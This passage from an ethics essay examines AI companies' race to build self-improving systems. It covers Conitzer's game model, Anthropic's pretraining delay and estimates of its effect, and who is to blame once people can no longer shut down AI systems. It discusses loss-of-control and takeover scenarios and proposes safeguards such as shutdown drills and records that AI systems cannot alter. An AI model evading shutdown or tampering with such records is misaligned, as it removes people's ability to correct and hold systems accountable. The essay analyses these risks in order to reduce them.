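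Simple arithmetic on Conitzer's table shows what a player who cared equally about both players would do, though he does not work this out himself. Starting raises a player's own payoff by 1 − r and lowers the other's by r, so it changes the total by 1 − 2r. An impartial player therefore starts only if r is below 1/2. If r is 3/4, she should refuse even if she is certain that the other will start, because the risks add up and a second process lowers the total by another 1/2.

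Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which the risks do not add up because either all such processes end in disaster or none do. He compares this to two people who rent halves of a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one person's candles will burn down the whole building. A tenant living there alone would never light one. But if the neighbour has already lit candles, lighting more adds no danger, so the tenant may as well enjoy them. In the game, if the other player has started, joining adds a benefit of 1 at no extra risk to anyone, so even an impartial player would join.

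This is the best case for the company's argument, but it needs two facts that the company may not have. The first is that the rival will start. Suppose r is 3/2 and the risks do not add together. Joining then raises the total by 1 if the rival starts and lowers it by 2 if the rival does not. To justify joining, an impartial player needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the rival will start. A self-interested player needs to be only one-third sure, because she ignores the damage to the other player. A company that wants to start will obviously be tempted to believe that its rival will too.

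The other fact is that a second process adds almost no risk, though Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two extremes. Suppose a second start adds half as much damage as the first, and r is still 3/2. If the rival has already started, the company gains 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 by joining and the rival loses 0.75, so joining is good for the company but bad overall.

Conitzer acknowledges that the model leaves out a good deal. It treats starting as a single decision, although a company may drift into it gradually. The two players choose once and at the same time, so neither can wait to see what the other does. Only the two players suffer the damage. If eight other groups faced the same damage and got no benefit, an impartial player would start only if r were below 1/10. The benefits could also spread. Conitzer sets the benefit of someone else's start to 0 and says that this does not affect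 his argument. That is true for self-interested players, but the choice matters a great deal for an impartial one. If each start were also worth 1 to the other player, through better medicine for instance, and only the two players faced the damage, an impartial player would start whenever r was below 1.

Perhaps the most important omission is that players can change the numbers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, so how to build it matters as well as whether to. Amodei hopes that a careful company at the front of the field will lead others to copy its methods, which would lower r for everyone. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic's lead encourages others to race towards superintelligence, while the safety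 standards it encourages them to adopt are still far too low. If Mowshowitz is right, a company that says its rivals will start anyway may be helping to cause them to start.

The argument doesn't work as a general excuse for individuals either. Conitzer mentions Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 after posting that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". If Anthropic found an equally good replacement, the resignation may have done little to slow its research. But the post went viral and brought the issue to a much wider audience. Coxon could not have counted on that, and a calculation about replacement would have missed it.

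### Six weeks or three days

Amodei announced that in November 2026 Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph that gives the dates as November to January and the main purposes as better alignment and better protection of the model's weights, the numbers that someone would need to steal to copy it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

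Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled the effect and estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The group expected waiting periods to have a larger effect.

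| Measure | AI Futures Project: full automation of AI research | AI Futures Project: automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each model, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei suggests as a legal requirement | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 37 days and a 60-day wait by only 126, because researchers would keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace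 the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85.

The estimates are uncertain, and days of delay are only part of what a consequentialist should count. If the six weeks produced a method that cut the chance of losing the intended aims from 5% to 4% in every later generation, the chance that those aims survive 20 generations would rise from 36% to 44%. If the method improved only the next model, that chance would hardly change. So how much credit the company deserves for the delay depends mainly on what it could reasonably expect to do with the time. But the estimates make it hard to defend the delay as a way of giving the world more time, and an expensive gesture can mislead people into thinking the problem is under control.

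*Pacing the Frontier* points out that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. The game shows why these tools matter. With r at 3/4 and risks that add up, an agreement not to start raises each player's payoff from −1/2 to 0, but each could gain 1/4 by secretly breaking it, so the agreement needs inspectors. In the flammable house, with r at 3/2, neither tenant wants to light a candle if the other won't, so trust may be enough.

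Amodei supports coordination, first among companies in democracies and then with China, but he considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause research as soon as possible to gain time to negotiate one. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as America could without falling behind.

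They disagree about how long alignment will take and what China would do, both questions of fact that nobody can answer with much confidence. Either way, competition can excuse a company for not stopping alone only if stopping alone would do little good. It doesn't excuse a company that could help create a limit on everyone but lobbies against it.

### After nobody can stop it

Suppose a company starts the process, and some generations later people find they can no longer shut it down. A system then causes a disaster. The staff on duty say, truthfully, that there was nothing they could do.

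Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so their task of stopping the system has ended. They may still have others, such as warning people, protecting hospitals and power stations, and helping victims. But their lack of control on the day of the disaster doesn't excuse whoever gave that control away. Philosophers call this reasoning tracing, because it follows responsibility for an event back to an earlier choice. It also applied to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's drunk driver.

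Manuel Vargas, who defends blame as a practice, criticised tracing in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005). His example is Jeff, a rude manager who lays off employees without any thought for their feelings. Jeff is like this because at fifteen he decided to imitate the jerks who were popular with girls. His rudeness traces back to that decision, but a fifteen-year-old could hardly have foreseen its effect on employees he would meet decades later. Tracing requires an earlier moment at which someone could have foreseen the harm, and we may often fail to find one.

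The objection is weaker in the case of AI companies. Their managers are adults with technical advice, the interval may be short, and their employees have publicly described this kind of danger. The objection is stronger if the harm is at Conitzer's third level. Even then, a manager could foresee that people might need to stop the system for some reason, so removing their power to stop it was a serious decision.

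The person who made the last decision is not always the most blameworthy. She may have signed the order because a rival had already started and her board had dismissed everyone who objected. The board then bears much of the blame, perhaps more than she does. If the successors came to understand moral reasons, some of them might be to blame as well.

Tracing also affects who pays for harm. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says AI companies should be liable for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that courts should divide responsibility by fault. After AI systems have designed 20 generations of successors without people, the only human carelessness a court could find might be in the original decision to start. The company should therefore have to keep its records of that decision where its own systems cannot alter them.

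People may also lose control of AI systems gradually, through many small decisions. Suppose ten managers each approve a change that makes the company faster but lowers the chance that people could stop a dangerous system by ten percentage points, so that together the changes take it from 100% to zero. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that people will need to stop such a system, and that failing to do so would kill a million people. Each change then adds 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 5,000 expected deaths. No manager can excuse her change by saying that the company still had some control afterwards, or that it had little left to lose.

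Conitzer suggests that gradual change may be why people could end up lighting candles in a flammable house. They were used to small candles, which were safe, and kept lighting candles when only large ones were available. He also notes that people could turn a gradual change into a definite decision by drawing a red line beforehand. For example, a company might decide that no model may begin training a successor unless people have shown in a drill that week that they can stop it. Someone would then have to sign off by name on going ahead without the drill.
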